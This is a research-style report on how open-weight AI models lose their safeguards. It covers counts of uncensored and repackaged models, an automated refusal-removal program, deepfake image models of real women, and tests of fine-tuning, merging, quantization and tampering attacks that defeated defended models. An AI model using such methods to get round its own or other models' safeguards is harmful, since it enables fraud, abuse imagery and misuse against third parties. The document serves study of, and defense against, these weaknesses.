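Flowers (2008), in *Harnessing the hackers*, introduced the term "outlaw innovation" for user modifications that the maker opposes or tries to prevent. The conference paper behind that article, Flowers (2006), *Harnessing the Hackers*, defines outlaw users as people who actively oppose or ignore the limits that products, technical standards or laws impose on them. This definition includes people who only void a warranty as well as people who break into computers. It also includes anyone who, against the developer's wishes, trains a model to stop refusing requests, whatever they want the model for.

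Outlaw users consist of a small technical elite who make the modifications and a much larger group who adopt them. Because the internet connects the two groups, a few skilled people can have a disproportionate influence, which Flowers calls a magnifying effect. His clearest case is the music-sharing service Napster, which had 26.4 million users at its peak in February 2001. Its dependence on central servers made it an easy target for lawsuits, and it shut down that July. By then, programmers had released a file-sharing system that needed no central server.

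Companies sometimes come to support people who modify their products without permission. Computer game companies at first only tolerated players who altered their games, but later began to supply tools for doing it. Valve bought Counter-Strike, a player-made modification, and hired its lead developer.

The best evidence on motives comes from Schulz and Wagner (2008), in *Outlaw Community Innovations*. In 2005 they surveyed 2,256 people through two websites for people who had altered their Microsoft Xbox game consoles to run software that Microsoft hadn't approved. About 20% had written some of that software, and the rest only used it. Of the writers, 22% had worked on getting past the console's security, or about 4% of everyone surveyed.

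Of the respondents, 94.6% had installed a free media player that did far more than Microsoft's own software. The fun of hacking was an important motive for 78% of the writers and 63% of the adopters. But being able to play pirated games was also important to 58% of the writers and 66% of the adopters, and the average respondent owned about 53 games, only 13 of them originals. The same person often had both innocent and illegal motives. The writers cared less about reputation than other research on why people share their work would suggest. While 96% wrote software because it was fun and 88% to improve their skills, only 45% did so to gain prestige among fellow Xbox users.

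The survey reached only people who visited those two websites and chose to answer. All respondents were male, and their average age was 23. Still, the survey gives reason not to infer a user's motive from a modification, since the same altered console could play home movies and stolen games.

A maker's objection to a modification is also a poor guide to who gets hurt. Console makers often sell hardware cheaply and profit from games, so an owner who uses an Xbox only as a media player may cost Microsoft money, but no one else. A novelist who removes a model's refusals to write a murderer's dialogue goes against the developer's wishes but harms no one. Someone who trains an image model on a stranger's photographs to make sexual pictures of her does serious harm, even if the model's developer never objected. Studies of outlaw innovation mostly weigh the maker's losses against its gains, so they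 rarely cover victims who are neither makers nor users.

### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) has the most detailed count of deliberate removals. The researchers searched Hugging Face for terms that people use to advertise uncensored models, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They then used GPT-5 to discard the 30% of the 17,727 results that it classified as irrelevant and sort the rest into 3,471 original models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. All of them appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026.

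In this count, an original is a model whose safety behavior somebody has intentionally changed. A repackaged copy is the same model, compressed or converted to make it easier to run. There are about 2.4 copies for each original. Originals and copies are mostly made by different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, who made originals, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who made copies. Only 24% of the producers also made copies.

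Most producers (61%) published only one model, although the 22 most active accounts made 31% of the originals. Redistribution is far more concentrated, since three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with people asking for conversions. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and models without refusals are a small and apparently incidental part of its output. A model with a safeguard removed can therefore be spread by someone who has no particular interest in removing safeguards.

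A model is hard to withdraw once other people have copied it. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies under other people's accounts, and deleting the originals would have left those copies in place. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's page and models disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies of the models remained. The researchers conclude that redistributors are the narrowest point in the supply. That is true of the current supply, but users may move to other sources if redistributors are removed, as Napster's users did.

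The data have several weaknesses. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, so the error rate is unknown. The search covered only Hugging Face and counted pages rather than distinct sets of weights. It was exhaustive for 15 prolific accounts but relied on search terms to find everyone else, which probably exaggerates the share of originals from the biggest producers. A model with its refusals removed but an ordinary name would have been easy to miss.

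### What automation changed

Removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work inside until late 2025, when someone released a program that automated the job. Producers published about 89 original models with refusals removed per month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

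The program explains much of this increase but perhaps not all of it. 10a Labs attributes 54% of new originals in early 2026 to the program. If that share held for the whole period after the release, people using other methods published about 155 originals a month, well above the earlier rate of 89. Some of those 155 may have come from the program, since 21% of originals have no description of how they were made. More and better open models probably contributed to the increase too.

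The program's users were more likely to publish multiple models than people who removed refusals by fine-tuning, though tools that require less effort might be expected to attract more one-time users. Of the program's users, 49% published just one model, compared with 69 to 75% of those who fine-tuned, and the average was 4.6 models each. They also had less time to publish a second model, because the program was so new.

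People who remove safeguards seem to choose models for the same reasons as other modifiers. Chinese models made up 1% of new entries in the dataset in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have been roughly level with Western ones since. Over the same period, Qwen became the most popular base for derivatives of every kind. People removing safeguards also favored models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which fit on home computers. A developer releasing a small, capable and popular model should therefore expect versions without refusals, just as it should expect versions tuned for medicine or French.

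### Why other studies give different totals

Two earlier studies also counted models without safeguards on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598. Both counts are higher than the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found later, mainly because the three studies counted different things.

| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
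|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | Early March 2026 | September 9, 2025 | July 1, 2025 |
| Main way of identifying models | Search terms, then an AI classifier | Search terms, then fixed rules | Inference from related models and training data |
| Treatment of repackaged copies | Counted separately | Included in the total | Included in the total |
| Models that never had safeguards | Excluded by definition | Included if they matched a search term | Included |
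| Headline count | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | 8,608 | 11,598 |

Sokhansanj counted originals and copies together, and at least 53.5% of the 8,608 pages contained files in a format for home computers. The search terms also included "roleplay", which brings in models that people tuned to play characters, whether or not they touched the refusals. At the rate 10a Labs measured, producers would have published about 1,800 originals between January 2024 and August 2025, only about a fifth of Sokhansanj's total. (The comparison is rough, because Sokhansanj also included models from 2023.)

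Lin and colleagues used a broader definition and a more elaborate method. They mapped a network of 17,104 language models and the datasets behind them, labeled some of the models as having or lacking safeguards, and trained a program to infer the labels of the rest. The network can provide evidence when a model's description is uninformative, since the model might have a parent without refusals or training data full of harmful answers. The researchers tested 84 of the models they had identified as lacking safeguards and reported that all 84 lacked them.

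Their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including one that never had them. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is a base model that Mistral itself released, with no safeguards removed. Such models matter to someone worried about misuse, but they don't help a developer predict how often people will undo its safety training. The dates and definitions also differ too much to treat the similar totals, 11,598 here and 11,635 originals and copies combined in the later study, as agreement.

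Downloads put these numbers in perspective. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million for the whole set, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. A single popular version of Qwen had 38.4 million at the time. Five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads in the set. (The study's abstract gives the figure for the top 5% of accounts, but the detailed results give it for the top five.)

The two studies seem to disagree about how much repackaged copies matter. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of the pages but only 10.1% of tracked downloads, and concluded that most users prefer the full versions. But the 10.1% is probably too low, because the same study attributes 21.5% of all downloads to one account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. The study may have undercounted these downloads because it relied on labels that many pages lack.

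Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five originals on 50 requests to see whether they really behave differently, which counting pages can't establish. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the originals with 19.2%. Some requests weren't dangerous in the ordinary sense but tested compliance with Chinese content rules, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The result for plainly harmful instructions, such as writing a script to defraud the elderly, is more telling, because compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

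### Image models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute studied a different kind of unwanted modification. On a large marketplace for image models, they found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Nearly all were made to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Together, the variants were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

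As with language models, a few uploaders were far more active than the rest. Of the 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 shared a single variant and one shared 975. In a separate sample of 2,083 such models from two sites, 96% depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the women had agreed to be depicted.

Most of these modifiers added a person's likeness to a model that could already draw people, so they didn't need to remove anything. Adding a likeness is the same operation as adding an anime character. A developer that predicts only whether people will strip out its refusals would miss this sort of harm.

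*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers more sites and more kinds of harm. The researchers searched eight hubs for image models that their makers advertised for purposes the hubs prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947 up to May 2026. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images, and 38% infringed intellectual property. Only 935 were for likenesses of real people, but the researchers used a limited set of search terms and counted only models whose descriptions made the purpose clear, so this figure doesn't show that such models had become rarer since the Oxford study.

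They also found that about 41% of the models had copies on more than one hub, and 12% were still available after the original hub had banned them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an online community that makes fake nude images, similarly reports that on one site where members found models, 63.0% of the models had been deleted from their original hub at least once but were still available to download.

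### What people want the models for

People who remove safeguards give reasons unrelated to hurting anyone, such as the horror fiction and erotic role-play that members of r/LocalLLaMA mentioned. Security testers need help with attacks so they can find weaknesses in their own systems. Someone living under political censorship may want a model that will discuss forbidden subjects. Sokhansanj suggests that some people might settle for a more flexible model, adjusted to their own values, if they had a choice besides a rigid model and one with no restrictions.

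Fisher (2010), in *The Implications for Law of User Innovation*, contends that the strongest reason to let people modify products is that modifying things is part of a flourishing human life, rather than any economic benefit. In his examples, which include fan fiction, fishing rods, basketball shoes and computer games, the person most likely to object is the maker. The argument supports a novelist who removes a model's safeguards much better than it supports someone who removes them to make fake nude pictures of a classmate.

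10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to a language model modified to remove refusals. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software 16%. GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

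Every application fell into one of these two groups, so the study classed none as harmless, not even among the document-processing software. The malicious group is also broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware as well as content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which might include erotic fiction for adults. As with the count of models, nobody checked the classifications by hand. An application's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it to commit a crime. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or seven each on average, so many probably have few users.

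The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth also didn't track the supply of models, since it began to accelerate before anyone had automated the removal of refusals. The acceleration coincided with improvements in software that makes downloaded models easy to run. Application developers seem to value convenience more than having thousands of models to choose from.

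Other evidence of harm is more direct but still patchy. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services running on models without safeguards. Some of the services offered malicious code or sexual role-play involving children. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal services. Some of the business is open and legal. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a well-known producer to make a model without refusals and sells access to it. Redistributors then made 73 copies of that model, just as they copy hobbyists' models.

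These findings fit the expectation that the people who remove safeguards are often not the people who do harm. The hacking applications that 10a Labs examined most closely used existing models without further modification. Their makers supplied instructions and connected the models to other software. So a developer can't estimate misuse by counting the people who modify its models, just as Microsoft couldn't have estimated piracy by counting the people who broke the Xbox's security.

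Evidence about how people use altered models on private machines is mostly anecdotal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions several people who said they had used altered models to make pornography, and one member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research a bombing. These claims don't show how often this happens, or whether the chat room member learned anything they couldn't have found with a search engine. Harm is much easier to establish when people use image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, because making the picture is itself the harm.

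### When one success is enough

Because copying is so cheap, a safeguard can fail for everyone as soon as one person removes it and publishes the result. If n people try, each with a probability p of succeeding and publishing, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 5,000 people independently try to remove a safeguard, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. Making the safeguard ten times harder to remove, so that each person has a 0.01% chance, lowers this to 39%. To reach 5%, the developer would have to reduce each person's chance to about 1 in 100,000.

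People who modify models differ in skill, which makes it more likely that at least one will succeed for a given average chance of success. If ten experts each have a 50% chance and the other 4,990 people have none, the average is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one expert succeeds is 99.9%.

The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. People who use the same program tend to succeed or fail together, and in November 2025 the new automated program produced 55.5% of that month's originals. In an extreme case, everyone relies on the same method, which has a 10% chance of working on the new model at all. If it works, each person has a 1% chance of succeeding and publishing. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that anyone succeeds is only about 10%, because nine times out of ten the method fails for all 5,000 people.

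The truth lies between these cases. The other 44.5% of that month's originals had no label linking them to the program and may have been made by other methods, so a model that resisted the program might still have had its refusals removed another way. People have already published many versions without refusals of the popular models released so far, so the calculation matters more for future models, if developers can train them to resist modification.

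Shared methods for removing safeguards also improve. If there is an independent 10% chance each month that someone finds a method that works, the chance that the safeguard fails within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The chance is about 15% within six weeks, which Hugging Face gives as the average period of engagement with an open model. A safeguard that held for six weeks would outlast most hobbyists' interest in an average model, but it would do less to stop a criminal who is willing to wait or to protect a model that stays popular for years.

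## How much safety training survives later modification

Most people who modify a model have no interest in its safeguards, but they can still weaken them. A safeguard's durability is how much of its effect remains after someone modifies the model, whether or not they meant to weaken the safeguard.

One way to measure durability is as a share. Suppose a model complies with a fraction c₀ of harmful requests before safety training, c₁ after it, and c₂ after somebody else has modified the model. The share of the safety training's effect that survives is

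S = (c₀ − c₂) / (c₀ − c₁)

If safety training cuts compliance from 90% to 10% and a later fine-tune raises it to 30%, S is 60/80, or 75%. A value above 100% means the modification made the model safer, and a negative value means it left the model less safe than before any safety training. Many researchers publish only the rise from c₁ to c₂, which measures the damage but not how much protection the safety training had provided.

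A safeguard may have to survive ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, merging or compression, and deliberate tampering. Surviving one is weak evidence that it will survive the others. Refusals often hold up fairly well under harmless fine-tuning but fail when someone deliberately tries to remove them. Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data makes tampering harder, but it doesn't stop harmless fine-tuning from weakening the model's refusals on other subjects.

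### Ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident. After they fine-tuned models including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on ordinary instructions with no harmful examples, the models became more willing to help with harmful requests.

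A year later, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, looked for the same effect in abusive language. They trained adapters for six small assistants on Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse. The share of toxic answers rose in five of the six models. For four of the six, the developers had also published the base model, so it is possible to calculate S:

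| Model | Base model | Developer's assistant | After harmless fine-tuning | Share surviving (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 117% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | −97% |

These shares are rough, since developers tune assistants for many purposes besides politeness. Hawkins and colleagues suggested two explanations for the losses. A model might lose its safety training and drift back to the behavior of its base, or it might take on the patterns of the new data. The second fits their numbers slightly better. The six assistants started between 0.6% and 6.3% and all finished between 5.8% and 8.8%, perhaps because they were tuned on the same data. Gemma-2B also went well past its base model's rate. Six small models are limited evidence, but if this holds more generally, a developer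 forecasting accidental damage should find out what data people will use and worry less about how safe the model was at release.

The researchers also tested 12 variants that other people had published. Eight were more toxic than the assistant they came from, and four were slightly less so. The makers' intentions did not reliably predict how much toxicity changed. Two variants were meant to remove refusals, and toxicity rose from 6.3% to 10.0% in one but only from 0.6% to 0.8% in the other. A model can stop refusing requests without becoming abusive, so a test of one behavior may miss the loss of another.

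#### Published derivatives in 2026

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured refusals more directly. From about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, they chose a varied set with informative model cards. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B families, including the originals, on 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks. They scored each model separately, out of 100, on handling harmful requests, resisting misuse for hacking, answering harmless requests that sound alarming, and general ability.

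The average Llama derivative scored 4.9 points lower than Meta's assistant on harmful requests. That average includes Meta's own base model, which wasn't made from the assistant. Without it, the other seven scored 3.1 points lower on average. The base model, which has no safety training, scored 17.5 points below the assistant. By that standard, the seven derivatives kept about 82% of the safety training's effect on average. Individual results varied widely. One derivative kept only 19%, while another scored 6.2 points higher than the assistant.

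The four Qwen derivatives scored 0.7 points higher than their original on average. A coding model lost 13.5 points, while a model tuned to write commands for other software gained 18.5. But the command-writing model also did 29.7 points worse on harmless requests, because it refused far more of them. All four derivatives refused more harmless requests than the original did, which is a reason to distrust any safety improvement reported without a test for excessive refusal.

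Another result casts some doubt on the scores. Somebody had deliberately removed the refusals from one Llama derivative, yet it lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, while a model tuned for writing software commands lost 5.7. Either the removal had largely failed or the tests missed much of its effect. The sample also favors well-documented models and includes a few that people had made unsafe on purpose, so we can't use it to estimate how often derivatives in general are damaged by accident.

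Inspecting the weights was a poor substitute for testing. Han and Takahashi compared each derivative's internal pattern for refusal with its original's and found cosine similarities from 0.18 to 1.00 within the Llama family. These similarities had little relation to how much the derivatives' scores had fallen. Model cards didn't help much either, since models with similar stated purposes gave very different results.

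#### Medical, legal and financial models

Medical models are useful for studying accidental damage to safety training, since there are many of them and most of the people who tune them presumably want them to be safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication.

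The medical models broke the rules of medical ethics 3.4 percentage points less often on average than their original counterparts, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.451). Seven of the 14 were safer. Whether a model became safer depended a lot on who had tuned it. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion.

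This result is not very reassuring, because the Llama models that many of the medical models were built from broke the rules in 80.7% of cases on average, so there wasn't much safety left to lose. The result also suggests that medical tuning doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse medical harm, though a hospital might expect it to.

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. He trained adapters for three small models on medical, legal and financial data, repeated every run with three random seeds, and counted how many of 200 harmful requests each model failed to refuse.

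| Model | Before | After medical data | After legal data | After financial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama did not refuse requests even before this training, so its refusals could not decline. Paramkusham also repeated the experiment with misleading statements inserted into the training data, but this made no consistent difference. The two versions together covered 12 combinations of data and safety-trained model. Failures to refuse rose in 11 of them and fell by 1.7 percentage points in the other, Llama trained on the altered legal data. The average change across all 12 was an increase of 3.3 points.

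An earlier version of the same paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse about 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The scoring program identified refusals by phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often used a curly one. Once the program recognized both, the figure dropped to 10.2%. The scoring error was several times larger than any real effect of ordinary fine-tuning in the study, so differences between published durability figures may reflect scoring errors as well as real differences in durability.

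General safety tests can also miss real problems. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues tested a published medical version of Llama 2. It complied with none of 100 general harmful requests but with 28.8% of harmful medical ones. A financial version of Gemma 2 complied with 21% of the general requests and 71.8% of harmful financial ones. Specialized models may therefore do worst on harmful requests in their own field, which are the ones they are most likely to receive.

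The average loss in these experiments is modest, at around three percentage points for models with some safety to lose, but the spread matters more. Suppose 1,000 firms fine-tune a model, and compliance with harmful requests rises by 2 points for 950 of them and by 40 points for the other 50. The average rise is only 3.9 points, but 50 firms are running seriously weakened models and may not know it.

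### Merging and compression

Merging models can weaken a safeguard even if nobody involved meant any harm. Task arithmetic, one merging method, adds each fine-tune's weight changes, scaled by λ, to the base model's weights, W₀.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in a base model with no safety training, 0.60 in the safety-trained assistant, and 0.46 in a medical model trained directly from the base. Merging the assistant and the medical model with both λ at 0.5 gives 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53. Safety training raised the weight by 0.10, and the merge keeps only half of that increase. If the assistant were one of five equally weighted models and the only one with safety training, the merge would keep a fifth.

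If both parents are instead fine-tunes of the assistant, W₀ is 0.60, so the safety change is already in the starting point and merging can't dilute it. But the damage from each fine-tune can add up. If a medical fine-tune lowered the weight to 0.57 and a French one lowered it to 0.58, a merge with both λ at 1 gives 0.55. The merged model has lost half of the safety change, although the parents had lost only 30% and 20% of it. With both λ at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.575 and the loss is 25%, the average of the parents' losses.

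In a real model, refusals depend on many weights at once, so keeping half of the change in each weight doesn't necessarily keep half of the refusals. Still, the example suggests that anyone merging models should check whether every parent went through safety training and how strongly the recipe applies each parent.

Paramkusham tested whether merging could protect safety. He trained a separate "safety" adapter for each model and merged it at half strength with the medical, legal and financial adapters. In the two safety-trained models, failures to refuse rose by a further 1.3 points on average, which is close to no change. An earlier attempt to do the same merge had raised them by 9.1 points, and much of the explanation lies in the arithmetic. Writing B and A for an adapter's two matrices, d for the domain adapter and s for the safety adapter, and leaving out each adapter's fixed scaling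 factor, the intended merge was

B_d A_d + 0.5 B_s A_s

The earlier program had combined the matrices first and multiplied them afterwards:

(B_d + 0.5 B_s)(A_d + 0.5 A_s) = B_d A_d + 0.25 B_s A_s + 0.5 (B_d A_s + B_s A_d)

The safety adapter then counts for a quarter instead of a half, and the last two products belong to neither adapter. The program also dropped part of the safety adapter. So two people could merge the same adapters at what they think is the same strength and get models that differ in safety because their software combines the adapters differently.

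The safety adapter also had a problem. Applied to Gemma-2 2B alone, it raised failures to refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%. Paramkusham had trained it on the answers people preferred in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of those answers were helpful replies and few were refusals, so the training made a model that already refused nearly everything harmful refuse less often.

Hobbyists usually merge models to combine skills or styles, so his experiment doesn't closely resemble what they do. If the tests they use to pick a merge don't include harmful requests, nothing in the process favors one that still refuses them.

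Quantization can also alter the small weight changes made by safety training, because it rounds each weight. With a scale of 0.1, a weight that safety training moved from 0.211 to 0.234 is stored as 2 either way, so the change disappears. A weight that moved from 0.234 to 0.256 goes from 2 to 3, so a change of 0.022 becomes one of 0.1. Over millions of weights these errors should largely cancel out, which is why quantized models usually behave much like their originals. But the errors may not cancel out for a behavior that depends on small changes to particular weights. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024, in *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization*, that both kinds of modification left models easier to misuse.

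Quantized copies get less attention from safety researchers than their popularity justifies. Hawkins and colleagues noticed that many of the most-downloaded variants were quantizations but left them out of their study. This ought to be the easiest gap for a developer to fill, because anyone can produce the usual quantized formats and run the same refusal tests on them, whereas a developer can't get the private data a hospital might use for fine-tuning.

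### Deliberate tampering

Someone who wants to remove a safeguard can try many settings and keep the one that works best. Developers have tried to prepare for this in two main ways.

The first is to train against simulated tampering. The training program makes a copy of the model, modifies the copy as an attacker might, and measures how harmful its answers have become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process with other attacks. In general form, the program looks for weights θ that minimize

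L_use(θ) + γ × average over attacks a of L_harm(a(θ))

L_use is the model's error on ordinary tasks, a(θ) is the set of weights after attack a, and L_harm measures how harmful the resulting model is. A larger γ puts more emphasis on resisting attacks and less on usefulness. Because the average covers only attacks that somebody thought to include, the program can prepare the model only for those, and a real attacker may train for longer or with different data.

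The second approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Safety training teaches a model not to share what it knows but leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo that training. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it, which takes more data, more computing and some expertise. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological hazards from a model's pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through later fine-tuning as models with protections added after pretraining.

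Some developers try to get the same benefit more cheaply by making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous material. Unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than erase it. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which light fine-tuning restored hazardous behavior that a model had supposedly unlearned.

#### How long the defenses hold

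Researchers often measure resistance in training steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Papers that propose defenses often report that the defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. For comparison, an ordinary run in Paramkusham's experiment, which trained an adapter on 15,000 harmless examples, took about 1,400 steps. Steps vary in size, so the comparison is rough, but overcoming a defense that lasts several hundred steps takes no more effort than a hobbyist puts into a normal project. If the tenfold advantage of filtered pretraining data carries over, attackers would need thousands of steps to overcome it. That is a real improvement, but a determined and well-equipped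 attacker could still do it.

The original claims were so optimistic partly because of how defenses were tested. Qi and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. Hossain and colleagues point to the lack of a common standard, with each research group choosing its own attacks and its own measures of harm and usefulness. A defense that survives an attack under one set of training settings may fail under another, and its designers have little reason to keep looking for the settings that break it.

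TamperBench is an attempt at a common standard. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of modification, trying 40 configurations for each pairing of model and modification. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. They also counted an attack as successful only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some models would appear dangerous because they no longer refused anything, even though they were too damaged to give much useful help.

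Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. They included five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had specially defended. Two of these, TAR and ReFAT, had been trained against simulated tampering. Taking each model's highest score exaggerates the result a little, because some high scores are partly luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain failures in all 21 models. The worst result is more relevant here than the average because one published attack that works is enough to defeat a safeguard for everybody.

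More conventional safety work didn't reliably help either. Instruction-tuned models seemed to resist tampering better than base models in one of the two model families that allowed a comparison, and worse in the other.

These results are compatible with the findings on filtered data, because TamperBench tests whether a model will still refuse, and Hossain and colleagues deliberately left out defenses that rely on the model lacking dangerous knowledge. The two kinds of defense also protect against different harms. Filtering can work where harm depends on rare technical knowledge, as it does with some biological weapons. It can't do much about fraud, which relies on ordinary writing ability, and no one could filter out everything a swindler might use. It also doesn't stop a user from giving the model a technical document and asking for help with it. The developer must decide what to filter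 before pretraining starts, and some legitimate researchers will find the finished model less useful.

### Which test matches what users do

The three tests correspond to different groups of people. Most people who publish derivatives train an adapter or fine-tune a model for their own purposes, so studies of harmless fine-tuning describe them best. Many people who run a model locally use a quantized copy that someone else made, so they depend on the safeguards surviving compression. Tampering tests describe a small number of modifiers, but redistributors can copy those people's work and spread it to everyone else.

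Tampering benchmarks shouldn't stand in for tests of accidental damage, even when they include harmless data, as TamperBench does. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues report the most harmful configuration for each model and kind of modification. A clinic would choose the configuration that writes the best appointment letters, which need not be the most harmful one. TamperBench therefore shows how severe accidental damage could be, while Paramkusham's fixed recipe comes closer to measuring the usual damage.

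Repeated runs of the same fine-tuning recipe can produce models that differ widely in safety. In one attempt to preserve safety, Paramkusham trained Gemma-2 2B on financial data mixed with supposedly safe conversations, changing only the random seed between runs. The three resulting models failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of harmful requests. A developer that tests only one fine-tune before a release could therefore misjudge how well the model's safety training survives.

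A developer also has to decide what it wants the safeguard to achieve. Refusals that survive harmless fine-tuning are valuable for stopping a school's homework helper from giving dangerous advice by accident, even if an expert could remove them. But average results from harmless fine-tuning are almost irrelevant if the aim is to deny help to a capable criminal.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

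The person who fine-tuned a model is usually in the best position to repair it, since the original developer may not know that the derivative exists. Seth and colleagues sort more than thirty repair methods into four groups, which differ most usefully in what they require from the maintainer:

| Approach | What the maintainer needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the finished weights | The fine-tuned model and reference copies of the models behind it | A repaired model, within seconds |
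| Repeat the fine-tuning with added constraints | The starting model and the fine-tuning data | A new model, after hours of training |
| Train the model to forget harmful content | The finished model, examples to forget and examples to keep | A retrained model |
| Steer the model while it runs | Any model, plus prepared steering data | Changed behavior in that software only |

Someone who downloads a stranger's modified model usually can't use the second approach, because most makers don't publish their training data. Steering, like an outside filter, isn't part of the weights, so a maintainer who steers a model on a company server and then publishes the weights releases the unrepaired version.

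The easiest safeguard to try is an instruction reminding the model to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tested this on the 17 models that had followed harmful instructions most often, and violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also raised the smaller MedGemma model's refusals of *harmless* instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%, which would leave a hospital robot running it safe but almost useless.

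Simple ways of preserving refusals during fine-tuning often work poorly, although preserving them sounds better than repairing them later. When Paramkusham mixed general preference data into the training, failures to refuse rose by 9.6 points on average in the safety-trained models. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed almost nothing, because the models had barely learned to tell the two apart. Data made up of actual refusals might work better, but he didn't test any.

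Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that many protective methods guard only half of the problem. Suppose, as a toy case, that one layer has a weight of 2 and receives an input of 3 on a harmful request, so its output is 6, and that this output leads to a refusal. Fine-tuning could lower the weight to 1.5, which gives 4.5. It could instead change earlier layers so that the input falls to 2, which gives 4 even though this layer's weight hasn't moved. If both happen, the output is 3. Ignoring the small term in which both changes multiply each other, the total change is approximately

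W₀Δh + ΔW h₀

where W₀ and h₀ are the original weight and input, and ΔW and Δh are the changes. A method that limits only one of the changes leaves the other term free to grow.

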